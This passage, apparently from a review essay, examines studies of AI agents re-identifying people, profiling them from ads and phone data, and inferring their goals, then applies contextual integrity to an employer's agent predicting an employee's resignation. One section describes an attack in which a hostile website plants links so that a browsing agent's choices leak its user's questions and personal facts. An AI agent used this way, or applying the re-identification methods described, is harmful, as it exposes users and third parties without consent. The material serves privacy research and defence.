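Claude 4.5 therefore identified somebody in most cases where the user had only asked for analysis. This is partly because the researchers designed every task to need both tables, so trying to join them row by row was a natural way to start. The finding is still useful because companies give analysts tasks like this all the time. It means that an assessor can't judge the risk from the user's request alone.

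Refusals were rare. No agent refused an ordinary business question, but GPT-5 refused a quarter of the requests to find a named person from places and times, perhaps because these looked like surveillance. When the researchers added an instruction not to link records, Claude 4.5's linking rate on business questions fell from 77 to 7 per cent, and its score for completing the task fell from 0.97 to 0.92. When the request named a target, the same instruction cut Claude 4.5's task score from 0.99 to 0.45, whereas GPT-5 linked almost nobody and still scored 0.82.

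Every pair of tables in InferLink contains a match, so the test can't measure how often an agent invents one. It also leaves out near-duplicates, though real customer databases contain many people with similar records.

### Naming the owner of a phone

In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) ran real searches on 43 people in Switzerland who had agreed to take part. They simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's true home and workplace, adding false leisure stops and realistic errors. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then estimated the two addresses, looked up the home in a public buildings register, and searched directories, company websites and social media for a resident who fitted. The system stopped if the evidence became too weak, as it often would for a large block of flats.

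The researchers had searched by hand and concluded that 25 of the 43 participants were identifiable. The agents correctly named 18 of these 25, a recall of 72 per cent, or 42 per cent of all participants. They also gave one wrong name, so their precision was 95 per cent, but with only 19 names the true figure could plausibly be from about 75 to 99 per cent. Each attempt took 17 minutes on average and cost $2.24.

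Thees and colleagues compare their 72 per cent with a 2007 experiment in which Krumm named about 5 per cent of 172 drivers from their GPS traces. Krumm's figure covers every driver, so 42 per cent is the fairer comparison. That is still a large increase, but Krumm used real traces, and the simulated ones used by Thees and colleagues may have been cleaner. Nearly half the Swiss participants also lived in single-household buildings, where an address makes a name much easier to find. Among the 16 people who could not be identified, the system correctly stopped for 14, named the wrong person for one and picked the wrong household for another. Few of the other linkage tests checked for such errors.

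### Inferring attributes from advertisements

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from what people had written on Reddit. The models' first guesses were correct up to 85 per cent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. People have much less control over the advertisements they see than over what they post.

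*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) tested profiling on 435,314 advertisements that 891 Australian volunteers saw on Facebook between 2021 and 2023. A browser plug-in collected the advertisements, and the volunteers answered a questionnaire about themselves. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advertisement, drew conclusions from each browsing session and combined these conclusions into a profile. The researchers compared the profiles' accuracy with that of guesses based on national census and election data.

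The census is a weak basis for comparison here because the volunteers differed from the country as a whole. For instance, only 3 per cent of them preferred the Liberal-National Coalition. A harder test, made possible by the sample's published demographics, is to compare the results with ignoring the advertisements and always guessing the volunteers' most common answer.

| Attribute | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Best guess from national data | Most common answer in the sample |
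|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 50% | 64% |
| Age (7 brackets) | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| Party preference (5 options) | 40% | 20% | 37% |
| Education (3 levels) | 45% | 27% | 42% |
| Employment (3 categories) | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9% | 9% | 16% |

The advertisements clearly revealed something about age and gender. For party preference and education, most of the apparent gain disappears when the model is compared with guesses based on the make-up of the sample. A real snoop would not know that make-up, but an assessor should use this harder comparison to measure how much the advertisements revealed. UNSW's announcement of the study, *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026), suggests that even inexact predictions can reveal a person's financial situation. The model's income predictions were off by 2.7 brackets on average, against 3.1 for always guessing the most common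 bracket in the census.

Chen and colleagues also say that short observation is enough for useful profiling. But in their own results, the model got gender right 59 per cent of the time and age 20 per cent from a single session, and did far better on both when it had a person's whole history.

In the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 223 times cheaper and 52 times faster than people at judging 100 sessions. It took 138 seconds and cost 18 cents, while six annotators needed about two hours, which would cost $40 at $20 an hour. Gemini beat the annotators on education and employment, but it was right about gender in 60 per cent of those sessions, while the annotators averaged 74 per cent. GPT-5 reached 76 per cent on gender. The researchers did not calculate its cost, but the gap between Gemini and the annotators is so large that a more expensive model would probably still be much cheaper than a person.

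### Inferring attributes from a phone

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested what AI models could infer from far more intimate data. They paid 465 people in the United States to install Priva-See, an app that read their calendar, contacts, current location and ten photos. The app chose photos likely to be revealing, such as screenshots and pictures in folders with names like "private". Two open models from Meta's Llama family then produced five inferences about each person, and participants rated the inferences about themselves.

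Participants rated 49 per cent of the inferences accurate, 17 per cent somewhat accurate and 18 per cent extremely inaccurate. Many of the inferences concerned health, money or relationships, and a few came close to undisclosed intentions. For example, the system inferred from an ultrasound image and a picture of a parenting website that someone might be preparing for a new baby.

These ratings measure only precision. The system chose which five inferences to show, favouring those it expected to be accurate, sensitive and specific, and nobody counted what it missed. Some of the successes were also easier than they sound. Reading a policy number off a photographed insurance card takes no inference, and about a quarter of the statements referred to "you or someone close to you", which makes them true of far more people than statements about "you" alone. Radway and colleagues contrast their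 results with an earlier finding that data brokers were 24 per cent accurate on age and gender together, but the brokers had to answer a fixed question about everybody, so the two figures are hardly comparable. The researchers are more convincing when they say that a company with better models and all of someone's photos would probably do better than Priva-See did.

Of the inaccuracies that participants explained, a third involved a wrong assumption about income, often because the system inferred that someone in a wealthy area was wealthy. Another 19 per cent involved timing, such as treating a participant's past involvement in something as current. In 12 per cent, the fact was true of someone else. For example, the system inferred that one participant owned or rode a horse, but the person in the photo was the participant's daughter. Errors of timing and identity would be especially damaging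 in an inference about someone's plans.

After seeing the inferences, participants were less comfortable giving a social media app access to any of the four kinds of data. Their comfort fell most for photos and least for contacts, which they had already been reluctant to share. About half said they would change how they granted permissions, and 13 said they would share more. Participants were only stating their intentions, and they may have sensed which answer the researchers hoped for. Surprisingly, they were comfortable with 66 per cent of the accurate inferences but only 27 per cent of the extremely inaccurate ones. One participant whose income the system had overestimated worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe it.

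### Memory or inference

A model might identify someone because it read about them during training. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit, though probably not on LinkedIn profiles. Their system found more people when it reasoned for longer, which they say suggests it was doing more than remembering. This is only partial evidence, since longer reasoning could also help a model use what it remembers.

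An assessor needs to know whether a model inferred a person's identity or remembered it from training data, though the difference hardly matters to the person identified. A model that did well by remembering old forum posts may do worse on an account opened last month. The AOL logs are particularly risky as test material because they have been public for two decades. Memory can't explain success on InferLink's invented tables, and it is very unlikely to explain what Priva-See found in private calendars and photos.

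### Designing a lawful test

Strangers' public posts are not automatically fair test material, and data protection law may still apply to them. The safest real subjects are adults who have agreed to this particular test. Their consent should cover the search for their identity, the kinds of sensitive conclusions the agent might reach and any outside company whose model will process the data. Thees and colleagues set a good example. They did not select people for being easy to find online, they restricted the agents to public sources and banned fake profiles and other deception, and they kept the true answers where the agents could not reach them. They also tuned the system on six separate traces before running it on the participants.

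A participant's consent does not cover the other people whose information is on their phone. For example, Priva-See inferred from one participant's calendar that a sister-in-law was pregnant. To protect these people, an assessor can replace the contacts, relatives and colleagues in the data with invented ones before giving it to the agent, or ask for a calendar written for the test.

Invented subjects are better for tests too intrusive to try on a volunteer. The assessor can follow Ko and colleagues' checklist, which requires a plausible reason for the analyst to have both sets of records, information that real systems would collect, and no shared identifier that would make the match trivial. An invented person has no real web pages, so any name an agent finds on the open internet will belong to a stranger. If the agent has live web access, the assessor should put invented pages on a closed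 network and let the agent search only those.

The test needs hundreds of subjects who have no match. If an agent reports no false matches for 300 of them, its false-match rate is probably below 1 per cent. The Swiss study had only 16 unidentifiable people, too few to detect anything but gross errors. Some tasks should be ordinary office work, and the assessor should check both the agent's working and its answer for identities nobody requested. Each case needs several runs because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time.

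For attributes, the assessor should fix the questions in advance and have participants record their answers before seeing the agent's. The agent should have to answer or decline every question, so that it can't improve its score by choosing easy ones. If participants also rate free-form statements, the assessor should include a few from an invented person's profile to measure how often participants accept vague statements that could describe anybody.

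The results of such a test are sensitive. Priva-See deleted participants' raw data after producing the inferences, and deleted the inferences from its server after the phone had downloaded them. An assessor can similarly keep the scores and error types but destroy the profiles. Participants should know beforehand that they may see something upsetting or false, and should be able to stop at any point.

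## Testing whether an agent can predict undisclosed plans

Researchers can't look up whether someone means to resign, so they need another way to check inferences about intentions. They can ask the person, wait to see what the person does, or set the goals themselves in an artificial task. These methods measure different things, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the others.

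### Asking the subject

Shaikh and colleagues' General User Model is the system that mistook a phishing email for a participant's own interests. When it works from a screen, it takes a screenshot whenever the person types or clicks, and a vision model describes what is on the screen and what the person did. A language model then explains what this suggests about the person, writes a statement about them, and rates its confidence in the statement out of 10. The system also finds similar earlier statements and revises them to fit the new evidence.

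The revision step can turn a few observations into a firm conclusion. In one of the researchers' examples, the model gave a 6 to the statement that the user sometimes looked at ice-cream recipes while writing, and another 6 to the statement that the user had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised statement, that ice-cream recipes regularly distracted the user, got a 10, the highest possible rating, even though it is a stronger claim than either original and so should need more evidence.

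The calibration figures for this system come mainly from the email test. The researchers also ran it on five people's screens for five days. These participants judged 79 per cent of the sampled statements correct, slightly more than in the email test, but the Brier score was much worse, at 0.28. Rating every statement 79 per cent likely would have scored 0.17, and even rating them all 50 per cent likely would have scored better than the system. Shaikh and colleagues still call the system calibrated and attribute the error to underconfidence, meaning that it gave low ratings to true statements. The ratings may have put the statements in roughly the right order, but an assessor shouldn't read them as probabilities.

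The 79 per cent also covers very different kinds of statement. Some were plain facts, such as where a participant worked. Others were closer to a plan, such as the system's conclusion that one participant was unhappy with their job, which the participant agreed with. The researchers give no separate figure for plans, and some of the plans took little inference. Gumbo, the assistant built on the system, impressed one participant with a moving schedule that accounted for the budget, the roommate and the move-in date, but the participant had been discussing the move with the roommate on the same computer.

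In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) tried to infer what people were working towards in life. Their system, Tempo, monitored the computers of 14 people for a week. It grouped single operations, such as a search, into purposeful actions, actions into recurring activities, and activities into "strivings", a term from psychology for pursuits that outlast any one project. Participants had first answered 12 questions about their roles, routines, sources of stress and priorities. At the end of the week, they rated the accuracy of each inferred goal from −3 to +3, and gave 80 per cent of the goals at least +1.

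Tempo scored 79 per cent without the questionnaire, and the same when it also skipped the intermediate levels and went straight from screenshots to goals. The intermediate levels made the whole set of goals more representative of people's lives, and the questionnaire made individual goals fit their priorities better, but neither much affected whether people called a goal accurate. Three such different systems may have scored nearly the same because they are all good, or because the participants were easy to satisfy.

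Sapkota and colleagues take the second possibility seriously. They mention the Barnum effect, in which people accept vague descriptions as specifically true of them, and report that several participants accepted goals they found validating without checking the evidence. The 80 per cent means very little if participants rate a stranger's goals nearly as highly as their own, so decoy statements would be as useful here as in a test of attributes.

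Being observed also changed people's behaviour. One participant worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp, so Tempo's records partly reflected how they wanted to behave rather than how they usually did. Tempo also recorded little about their health or relationships, and the goals it inferred leaned towards work.

One participant objected to a goal Tempo had inferred, saying "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer". Participants in the study could delete a wrong goal, but this error would have mattered a great deal in Dana's firm, where an employee couldn't delete it from a report that had already reached her manager. The subject also isn't always a good judge of the right answer. Another participant could tell that a goal was wrong but admitted to not knowing the real one.

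### Waiting to see what happens

In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) trained a model called LongNAP to predict what a person would do next on their phone. They compared its predictions with what the person did, so the check doesn't depend on what people believe about themselves.

The data came from a research archive of phone screenshots. The researchers picked 20 people who used their phones for at least an hour a day and took four weeks of each person's screenshots from spring 2021, 1.9 million in all. A vision model turned these into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds.

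LongNAP makes each prediction in two stages. In the first, called reasoning to retrieve, the model looks at the person's last 16 actions, writes a brief guess about what is going on, and uses that guess to search its notes from earlier predictions about the same person. In the second, called reasoning to predict, it revises the guess using the notes it found and predicts the next eight actions. In the researchers' example, someone has just read the reviews of a paper they wrote with colleagues. The search finds notes describing a person who puts off writing, likes to use the messaging app Slack, and shares work among collaborators. The model then predicts that they will check their experiments, open Slack and message their co-authors.

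Once a person's next eight actions have been recorded, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash compares them with the eight predicted ones and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. During training, LongNAP made several attempts at each prediction, and the training method reinforced the reasoning behind the higher-scoring ones. The notes from the best attempt were added to the model's memory. Each person had their own LongNAP, which was trained on the first two weeks of their data and had its final test on the fourth week.

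LongNAP averaged 0.38 in that test. Gemini averaged 0.27 when it could look up the person's earlier actions but had no special training. The researchers counted a prediction as well aligned if it scored at least 0.5, which usually meant it had the main actions right but differed in their order or in some details. LongNAP reached that score 17.1 per cent of the time. To measure its confidence, the researchers had it make 20 predictions from the same starting point and checked how closely they agreed. In the 10 per cent of cases where they agreed most closely, 25.9 per cent of predictions were well aligned.

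LongNAP therefore got the next two minutes roughly right about one time in six, or one time in four when it was most confident. That is a real achievement, because somebody holding a phone could do thousands of different things, but it is far too unreliable to act on without asking the person. The 36.3 per cent that the researchers also report is the share of cases in which at least one of 20 attempts succeeded, and nobody could have known beforehand which attempt to believe.

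Two minutes of phone use is an odd test of whether a model understands someone's plans. One participant regularly spent the day looking at houses, and LongNAP's notes describe someone working systematically through a map of properties and their photographs. Anybody reading those notes would suspect that this person was thinking of moving. But the test scored only the model's prediction of the next few taps, such as whether the person would open another photograph or return to the map. A model could therefore do well by learning people's habits without understanding their plans, or get the taps wrong despite understanding a plan perfectly.

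Habits probably explain a good part of the score. One of the two most predictable participants used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. LongNAP scored 0.46 on this person, but Gemini also reached 0.42. The paper compares LongNAP only with other language models, not with a simple rule such as assuming that people will continue what they are doing. Such a rule would have been a useful comparison, because one almost as simple nearly matched the full model in Baker and colleagues' maze experiments.

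The record of what people did is also imperfect, because a model wrote it. The researchers checked similar descriptions of computer-use recordings against human-written ones. Those that the vision model wrote from screenshots alone averaged 0.60 on the same similarity scale, and it had only screenshots for the phone data too. A prediction that matched someone's behaviour perfectly might so score well below 1. The same Gemini model provided both the training signal and the final scores, so LongNAP could have learned to make predictions that this model in particular scores highly. However, two of the researchers compared predictions by hand and preferred LongNAP's in 79 per cent of the comparisons that included it, which suggests that the improvement is real.

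For someone assessing the manager's agent, the most useful result may be how much LongNAP depended on the person's own history. The researchers also trained a single model on ten people and tested it on five others. The model could still keep notes on each new person, but its average score was only about 0.26, and its lead over Gemini shrank to 13 per cent. An outsider who wants to predict what Dana will do next does not have a month of her screenshots to train on.

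### Recovering goals that the researchers chose

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, set the hidden goals themselves, so there was no doubt about the right answers. They were studying misunderstandings between people and machines. In their example, someone asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the person's current account, which triggers overdraft fees. The person left some goals unstated because they were wrong about what the chatbot would do.

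The researchers turned this kind of misunderstanding into 500 planning puzzles about tasks such as stacking blocks. Each puzzle has an imaginary person with several goals, a robot that knows only some of them, and the complete plan that the person expects the robot to follow. A language model sees the plan, the goals the robot already knows, the true starting conditions, and the person's mistaken version of those conditions. It then has to work out the person's goals without a list of possible goals to score, which Gusmão and colleagues had given their models.

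Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that is small by current standards, performed best. Its best results were on puzzles about rovers, where it found 75 per cent of the hidden goals. But it found every hidden goal without adding a false one in only 56 per cent of those puzzles. In puzzles about satellites, it found 55 per cent of the hidden goals and got the whole set right just 15 per cent of the time. An agent can therefore be right about most of someone's goals and still usually be wrong about what they are trying to achieve overall.

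The models also invented goals. Qwen included at least one goal the person didn't have in 5 to 25 per cent of its answers, depending on the type of puzzle. Mistral-Small-24B did so in 82 per cent of the block-stacking puzzles, with an average of four invented goals each time. A missed goal makes an assistant less helpful, but Dana may lose a promotion if an agent investigating her invents one.

An obvious remedy is for the agent to ask the person. None of the models asked questions until the researchers prompted them to, with another language model playing the person. After asking, Gemma-4-26B got the whole hidden set of goals right in 55 per cent of the block-stacking puzzles, up from 18 per cent. But the model playing the person often simply listed the goals, so some of the improvement came from disclosure. It also sometimes gave false information. Qwen did slightly worse on the rover puzzles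 after asking, and the share of all its answers that contained invented goals rose from 11 to 36 per cent. The manager's agent could hardly use this remedy, because asking Dana would reveal what it suspected.

Stronger models would probably do better, but nobody has a complete and efficient plan of Dana's to give them.

### What a user's own agent gives away

Dana may have an agent too. If she asks it to compare notice periods or find out what a competitor pays, its searches and clicks are new behavioural traces, some of them visible to the websites it visits. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a hostile website could learn about an agent's user from such traces.

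The attacker in this study can't see the user's question or the agent's traffic to other sites, but controls one website and has placed a link to it on a page that the agent reads. On that website, the agent finds references on different topics and follows those that suit its task. The agent never sends the user's question to the attacker, but the references it follows reveal what the question is about.

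Liang and colleagues tested four agents, including OpenAI's Codex, with three language models. The agents answered 500 questions from the Stack Exchange forums and 378 conversational requests from 26 personas in a research dataset. They browsed a stored copy of the web after the researchers had inserted the link into 2,600 of its pages. The attacker's software got a readable trail of choices in 94 per cent of runs on the forum questions and 83 per cent on the conversations.

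The researchers report accuracy as F1, a combination of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. In runs with a readable trail, the software recovered the main concepts in the forum questions with an F1 of 0.89. From the conversations, it reconstructed facts about the personas, such as their location or employment status, with an F1 of 0.80. Forum questions about finance and about work and education were the most exposed, with an F1 of 0.93.

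A control experiment gives good reason to think the information came from the agent's choices. With Codex running on GPT-5.5, the software scored 0.81 on the forum questions, counting runs without a trail as zero. When the researchers replaced Codex's choices with random ones, the score fell to 0.10.

The study also reports that the attacker correctly inferred the user's "intent" in 70 per cent of the forum questions and 65 per cent of the conversations. Intent here means one of six types of request, such as asking for an explanation, a comparison or a recommendation, not a plan. If Dana's agent revealed her plan, it would be through the concepts, since asking about notice periods, pension transfers and a rival's salaries makes it largely clear what she is considering.

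These results show what a determined attacker might achieve, but they don't measure what ordinary websites do. The researchers knew from trial runs which pages the agents would visit early in their searches, and they put their link on those pages. A real attacker would first have to get a link onto such pages.

Four existing defences barely helped, and none reduced F1 by more than 0.03. They mark untrusted text, filter what goes into and out of the agent's tools, check that each action fits the user's task, or track where sensitive information goes. An agent that follows a relevant link is carrying out the user's task and sends no sensitive text, so these defences have nothing to block.

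In Liang and colleagues' own defence, the agent's software downloads everything a page links to, whatever the user asked, and the agent then chooses among the local copies. When the agent needs more material, the software mixes the necessary requests with random ones. The defence cut F1 to 0.39 for both the forum questions and the personas, but it required more than four times as many page downloads, and the language models processed between 10 and 30 per cent more text.

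The defence hides the truth among false leads. On the forum questions, the attacker's precision fell from 0.87 to 0.29, but recall hardly changed, so the right concepts were still on the attacker's list, with roughly two false ones for each. Someone who already suspected that Dana was leaving could still find confirmation in such a list.

### Whether the inference means anything

In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue against the belief, encouraged by high scores like these, that AI can infer everything from everything. They worry about scholars who accept it and conclude that the law should stop distinguishing sensitive data from other data, since any harmless record might reveal a sensitive fact. Engelmann and Nissenbaum agree that AI inferences strain laws that make this distinction, but think many of the inferences behind the scholars' conclusion are much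 weaker than their accuracy figures suggest.

Their main objection is conceptual overfitting, their term for forcing a complex concept to fit data that represent it poorly or are unrelated to it. One of their examples is a well-known study that claimed to find markers of depression in the colours of people's Instagram photos. Its researchers decided who was depressed by giving online workers a questionnaire. Clinicians use such questionnaires too, but alongside interviews, medical histories and physical examinations. A model trained this way learns which colours go with certain questionnaire scores, so its accuracy shows only how well it predicts those scores.

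Engelmann and Nissenbaum compare the choice of data in such projects to a drunk's search for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Tempo had a version of this problem. Its data came from computer activity, which was mostly work, so the life goals it found were mostly about work.

Proxy hopping, their second objection, means inferring one thing to infer another. One study they discuss inferred how someone was moving from their phone's motion sensor, then inferred the person's emotions from the movement. Each step needs its own correct answers to learn from, and a mistake in the first carries over into the second.

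Both objections are weaker against a prediction about an observable event. Whether Dana hands in her notice by 30 June doesn't depend on anyone's theory of resignation, and it can be checked in the personnel records. If an agent can predict resignations among people it has never encountered, its accuracy is informative even if nobody can explain why its evidence works. Engelmann and Nissenbaum warn that predictions without such an explanation may fail in a new setting. That is a good reason to repeat the test in another firm and another year, which would show whether the predictions still hold.

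Their first objection applies again when the agent claims to know what Dana intends, since people can intend to resign and then stay, or resign without having planned to. An assessor who treats every resignation as proof of an earlier intention is reducing a complicated state of mind to an event that is easy to record.

Proxy hopping is also likely in practice, because agents often infer a plan from an attribute they have already inferred. Suppose an agent infers from Dana's posts that she is unhappy at work, and such inferences are right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that 20 per cent of unhappy employees resign within a year, compared with 1 per cent of the others. The probability that Dana will resign within a year is then only about 16 per cent. An agent that goes straight from "unhappy" to "about to resign" ignores the more uncertain of the two inferences. An assessor can catch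 this error by checking the agent's predictions against actual resignations, rather than checking its claim about Dana's mood against her own account of it.

By this standard, Engelmann and Nissenbaum's criticism applies most to the goals that Tempo infers. Tempo inferred that one participant was developing a game to establish a professional identity outside his degree. Anyone could check that he was making a game, but no later event would show whether that was his reason. Sapkota and colleagues largely accept this, and say that people should treat such goals as interpretations, not facts. The criticism applies less to LongNAP, which predicts actions, but it still applies in part because another model had to describe the outcomes.

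### From private logs to public signals

These studies differ in what the system could see and in who or what decided whether it was right.

| Study | What the system saw | What it had to infer | What settled the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues (General User Models) | 200 emails or five days of screenshots | Statements about the person | The person's own judgement |
| Sapkota and colleagues (Tempo) | A week of screenshots and a questionnaire | Life goals | The person's own rating |
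| Shaikh and colleagues (LongNAP) | Weeks of phone screenshots | The next eight actions | A model's description of what happened |
| Sikes and Sreedharan | A complete plan and some of its goals | The remaining goals | Goals the researchers had set |
| Liang and colleagues | Choices made by the user's agent | The topic of a request and facts about the user | The original request and persona |

None of these studies tested the kind of agent Dana's manager wants, one that gathers scattered public signals about someone and predicts a plan that a later event can confirm. The three studies of real people used private screens, phones and inboxes, as Priva-See did to infer attributes. Success with private records doesn't show that an agent would succeed with public ones. Private messages often state plans outright, but people choose what to publish, and someone hiding a plan will choose carefully.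 An agent working from public pages may also link the wrong account to a person, whereas the owner of a screen is seldom in doubt.

LongNAP's 17 per cent isn't an upper limit on what an agent could learn about Dana either. A resignation takes weeks or months to prepare and may leave several public traces, and the agent has to predict one event instead of a sequence of taps. LongNAP also runs on a small model from 2025, and the researchers stopped training some versions while they were still improving. An assessor who has only these studies doesn't know how well the manager's agent works, and should say so to anyone who proposes to rely on it.

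A direct test is possible, though slow. The assessor would recruit volunteers from several employers and fix an event and a deadline, such as handing in notice within six months. The agent would see only what was public on the starting date and would estimate the probability that each person would hand in notice by the deadline. At the same time, the volunteers would privately record whether they intended to leave. The assessor could then score the agent's estimates against both what people intended and what they did. The question might start some people thinking about leaving, so it would be sensible to ask only half of them.

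Employers must not see the predictions before the deadline, or they might act on them and change the result. The test also has to be large. If 2 per cent of people resign in the period, the assessor needs 1,000 volunteers to expect 20 resignations. The scores also need a fair comparison, because a bad forecaster can score well when the event is rare. In this example, an agent that gave everybody a zero chance of resigning would get a Brier score of 0.02, far better than any reported for General User Models, without identifying anyone who was about to leave.

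## Judging whether an inference is appropriate

Even if a test like this showed that the manager's agent was usually right about who would resign, the manager would still need a good reason to have that information. Dana might have more to fear from an accurate agent than from an inaccurate one.

Contextual integrity gives an assessor a procedure for judging whether an inference is appropriate. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, where a flow is any transfer of information from one party to another. She rejects the common idea that privacy means secrecy. People who hold that idea tend to say that society must trade privacy for security or convenience, because both need information to flow. In her view, a tenant who gives a landlord details of their finances gives up no privacy, because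 landlords normally receive such information.

### The procedure

The assessor starts by naming the social context, such as healthcare, education or employment. Each context has its own roles, activities and purposes, and several contexts can share one place. If Dana tells a friend at the next desk about her divorce, the context is friendship, even though both are at work.

Next, the assessor describes the flow using five parameters:

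- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality or a judge's warrant

The description has to include people's roles, because it matters whether a recipient is the subject's doctor or a stranger. Leaving out a parameter can hide an important change. For example, a street camera removes reciprocity, which used to be the transmission principle. Nissenbaum points out that passers-by can see each other, whereas people on camera can't see who is watching them. Defenders of the camera may overlook this change when they say that anyone walking past could see the same people.

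The assessor then compares the flow with the existing norms for such information in that context. These norms include laws and unwritten customs, such as not asking colleagues what they earn. If a flow breaks an established norm, Nissenbaum presumes the norm is right, because it probably reflects a compromise between many interests. She admits that critics may find this naive, since some norms survive only because they suit powerful people.

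Good reasons can overturn the presumption. The assessor asks who gains and who loses from the new flow, how it affects values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it serves the purposes of the context. People often leave out this last question when they argue about privacy. It isn't obvious how to weigh an employer's interest in hiring healthy staff against a patient's interest in keeping a diagnosis private. But patients who expect employers to see their records may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. The purposes of healthcare can also count against the patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to the public health authorities.

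New technology often produces information flows with no clear precedent. Nissenbaum's 2010 book described the evaluation as comparing a new practice with an established one. By 2019 she thought an assessor could go straight from the five parameters to interests, values and purposes if there was no suitable practice to compare it with.

### The data food chain

An inference complicates the procedure because it produces a type of information that nobody sent. Nissenbaum compares this to a food chain, in which data higher up come from data lower down. In one of her examples, a priest at a party mentions that the first person to confess to him had committed a murder. Another guest says he was that person. Anyone who hears both remarks can work out that the guest is a murderer, although neither remark reveals it alone.

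Nissenbaum thinks companies rely on three assumptions when they draw inferences from customers' data. They assume that customers gave them the data in exchange for a service, that they can buy and sell it like other property, and that inferring more from data they already hold harms nobody's privacy. With these assumptions, a health insurer could buy a fitness-tracking company and predict its users' heart disease under the loose rules that apply to step counts.

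She objects that this confuses what a company can work out with what it is allowed to know. A heart condition is a different type of information from a step count, and patients expect doctors to keep it confidential. Similarly, Target's customers may accept that the shop knows which lotion and vitamins they bought, but that doesn't mean they accept it knowing about a pregnancy. A shop would normally learn of a pregnancy only if the woman chose to reveal it, as the women on the baby-shower registry did.

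The norms for an inferred fact may also restrict the records it is inferred from. People may want tighter limits on the same records once they learn what others can do with them. Americans supported tighter limits on the use of Social Security numbers once they understood how criminals could use them for fraud. Many also demanded limits on phone metadata, such as records of which numbers someone has called, after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how the National Security Agency was using it.

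Nissenbaum also compares such records to fertiliser, which is useful on a farm but can become part of a bomb. Nobody would defend making the bomb on the grounds that each ingredient was harmless. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security proposed that anyone buying more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate fertiliser should have to register, but it did not propose a ban.

She doesn't claim that the stricter norm always applies down the chain, only that an assessor must judge each new flow on its own merits, however sound the reasoning that produced the information. This is sensible, because the alternative would be unworkable. If lotion counted as pregnancy data, a chemist would have to guard every receipt like a medical file. The fertiliser proposal suggests a narrower rule, under which a shop could keep purchase records for refunds and restocking but would need a customer's permission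 to combine 25 products into a pregnancy score.

### Data without evident meaning

Nissenbaum admits that her theory does not cover some data at all. People have norms for things they understand, such as a salary or a diagnosis, but not for an electrical pulse from a mouse or a reading from a phone's motion sensor. She calls such pulses and readings "data primitives" and compares them to a mark in wet sand. One walker may see only a dent, another may recognise a man's footprint, and an experienced tracker may notice that the man was limping. Similarly, people can apply a privacy norm to an online search for syphilis, but not to the mouse click that started it.

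One manufacturer made sensor systems that control lights and temperature in large buildings. Anyone with a list of who works in which office could use the readings to tell when people were at their desks. The manufacturer still insisted that privacy had no place in the design, because the sensors recorded only heat, light and motion. An agent with these readings could count Dana's early departures as further evidence that she was going to interviews.

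Norms are even harder to apply when nobody puts the conclusion into words. Nissenbaum notes that machine learning can sort people into groups and treat the groups differently without any concept that describes them. Dana's employer might buy software that recommends pay rises for only some employees, without anyone realising that one group consists largely of people who plan to leave. A language-model agent is easier to judge in this respect because its conclusion is usually written in words. But it may also rely on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that people have no norms for.

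Nissenbaum argues that rival theories of privacy only postpone the difficulty. If privacy means control over information, for instance, people must consent to the collection of motion readings, but they can't meaningfully consent to something they don't understand. She also thinks waiting for obvious breaches would be a mistake, because the companies that make these inferences know what they can derive long before the public does. She wants companies to open their methods to inspection and prove that the results harm no one, including people the system is wrong about. These demands are reasonable, but she doesn't say what an inspection would involve.

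### Three recipients of the same plan

Whether it is appropriate to infer Dana's plan depends heavily on who receives the conclusion. The table compares three possible recipients.

| | Her employer | A recruiter | Her own assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Employment | The job market | Depends on the task |
| Dana's role as subject | Employee | Possible candidate | User |
| Sender | The manager's agent | The recruiter's agent | Dana, through her requests, emails and calendar |
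| Type of information | Her plan to resign | Her openness to a new job | Her plan to resign |
| Normal condition for the flow | Dana announces it when she is ready | The recruiter keeps it confidential | The assistant uses it only for her purposes |

The bottom row contains assumptions about ordinary working life, which an assessor should check against contracts and staff policies. A vignette survey would also help. In it, employees could rate short descriptions of a flow that differ in the recipient, the source of the information and the conditions. Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum have used such surveys to study privacy expectations, and found that people notice differences in all five parameters.

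An employer normally learns about a resignation from the employee, who chooses when to announce it as long as she gives the notice her contract requires. The agent changes both the sender and the transmission principle, because it tells the manager without Dana's knowledge. The fact that her profile and conference talk were public doesn't make this flow appropriate, because a talk about her work is a different type of information from a plan to leave.

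The employer could try to overturn the presumption against the flow. Losing staff is expensive, and an early warning would let the manager arrange cover or offer Dana a rise. But Dana might lose a promotion, and so might people who never meant to leave. Even if the agent's signals were independent, nearly half the people it flagged would be staying. The employer already has more power than Dana, and the inference would let it act before she has secured another job.

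The flow also conflicts with the purposes of employment. If employees discover that the firm treats conference talks and new certificates as signs of disloyalty, they will have a reason to avoid both, and the firm will lose skills it wants its staff to develop. The agent's evidence will also get worse, because people who are planning to leave will hide the signs.

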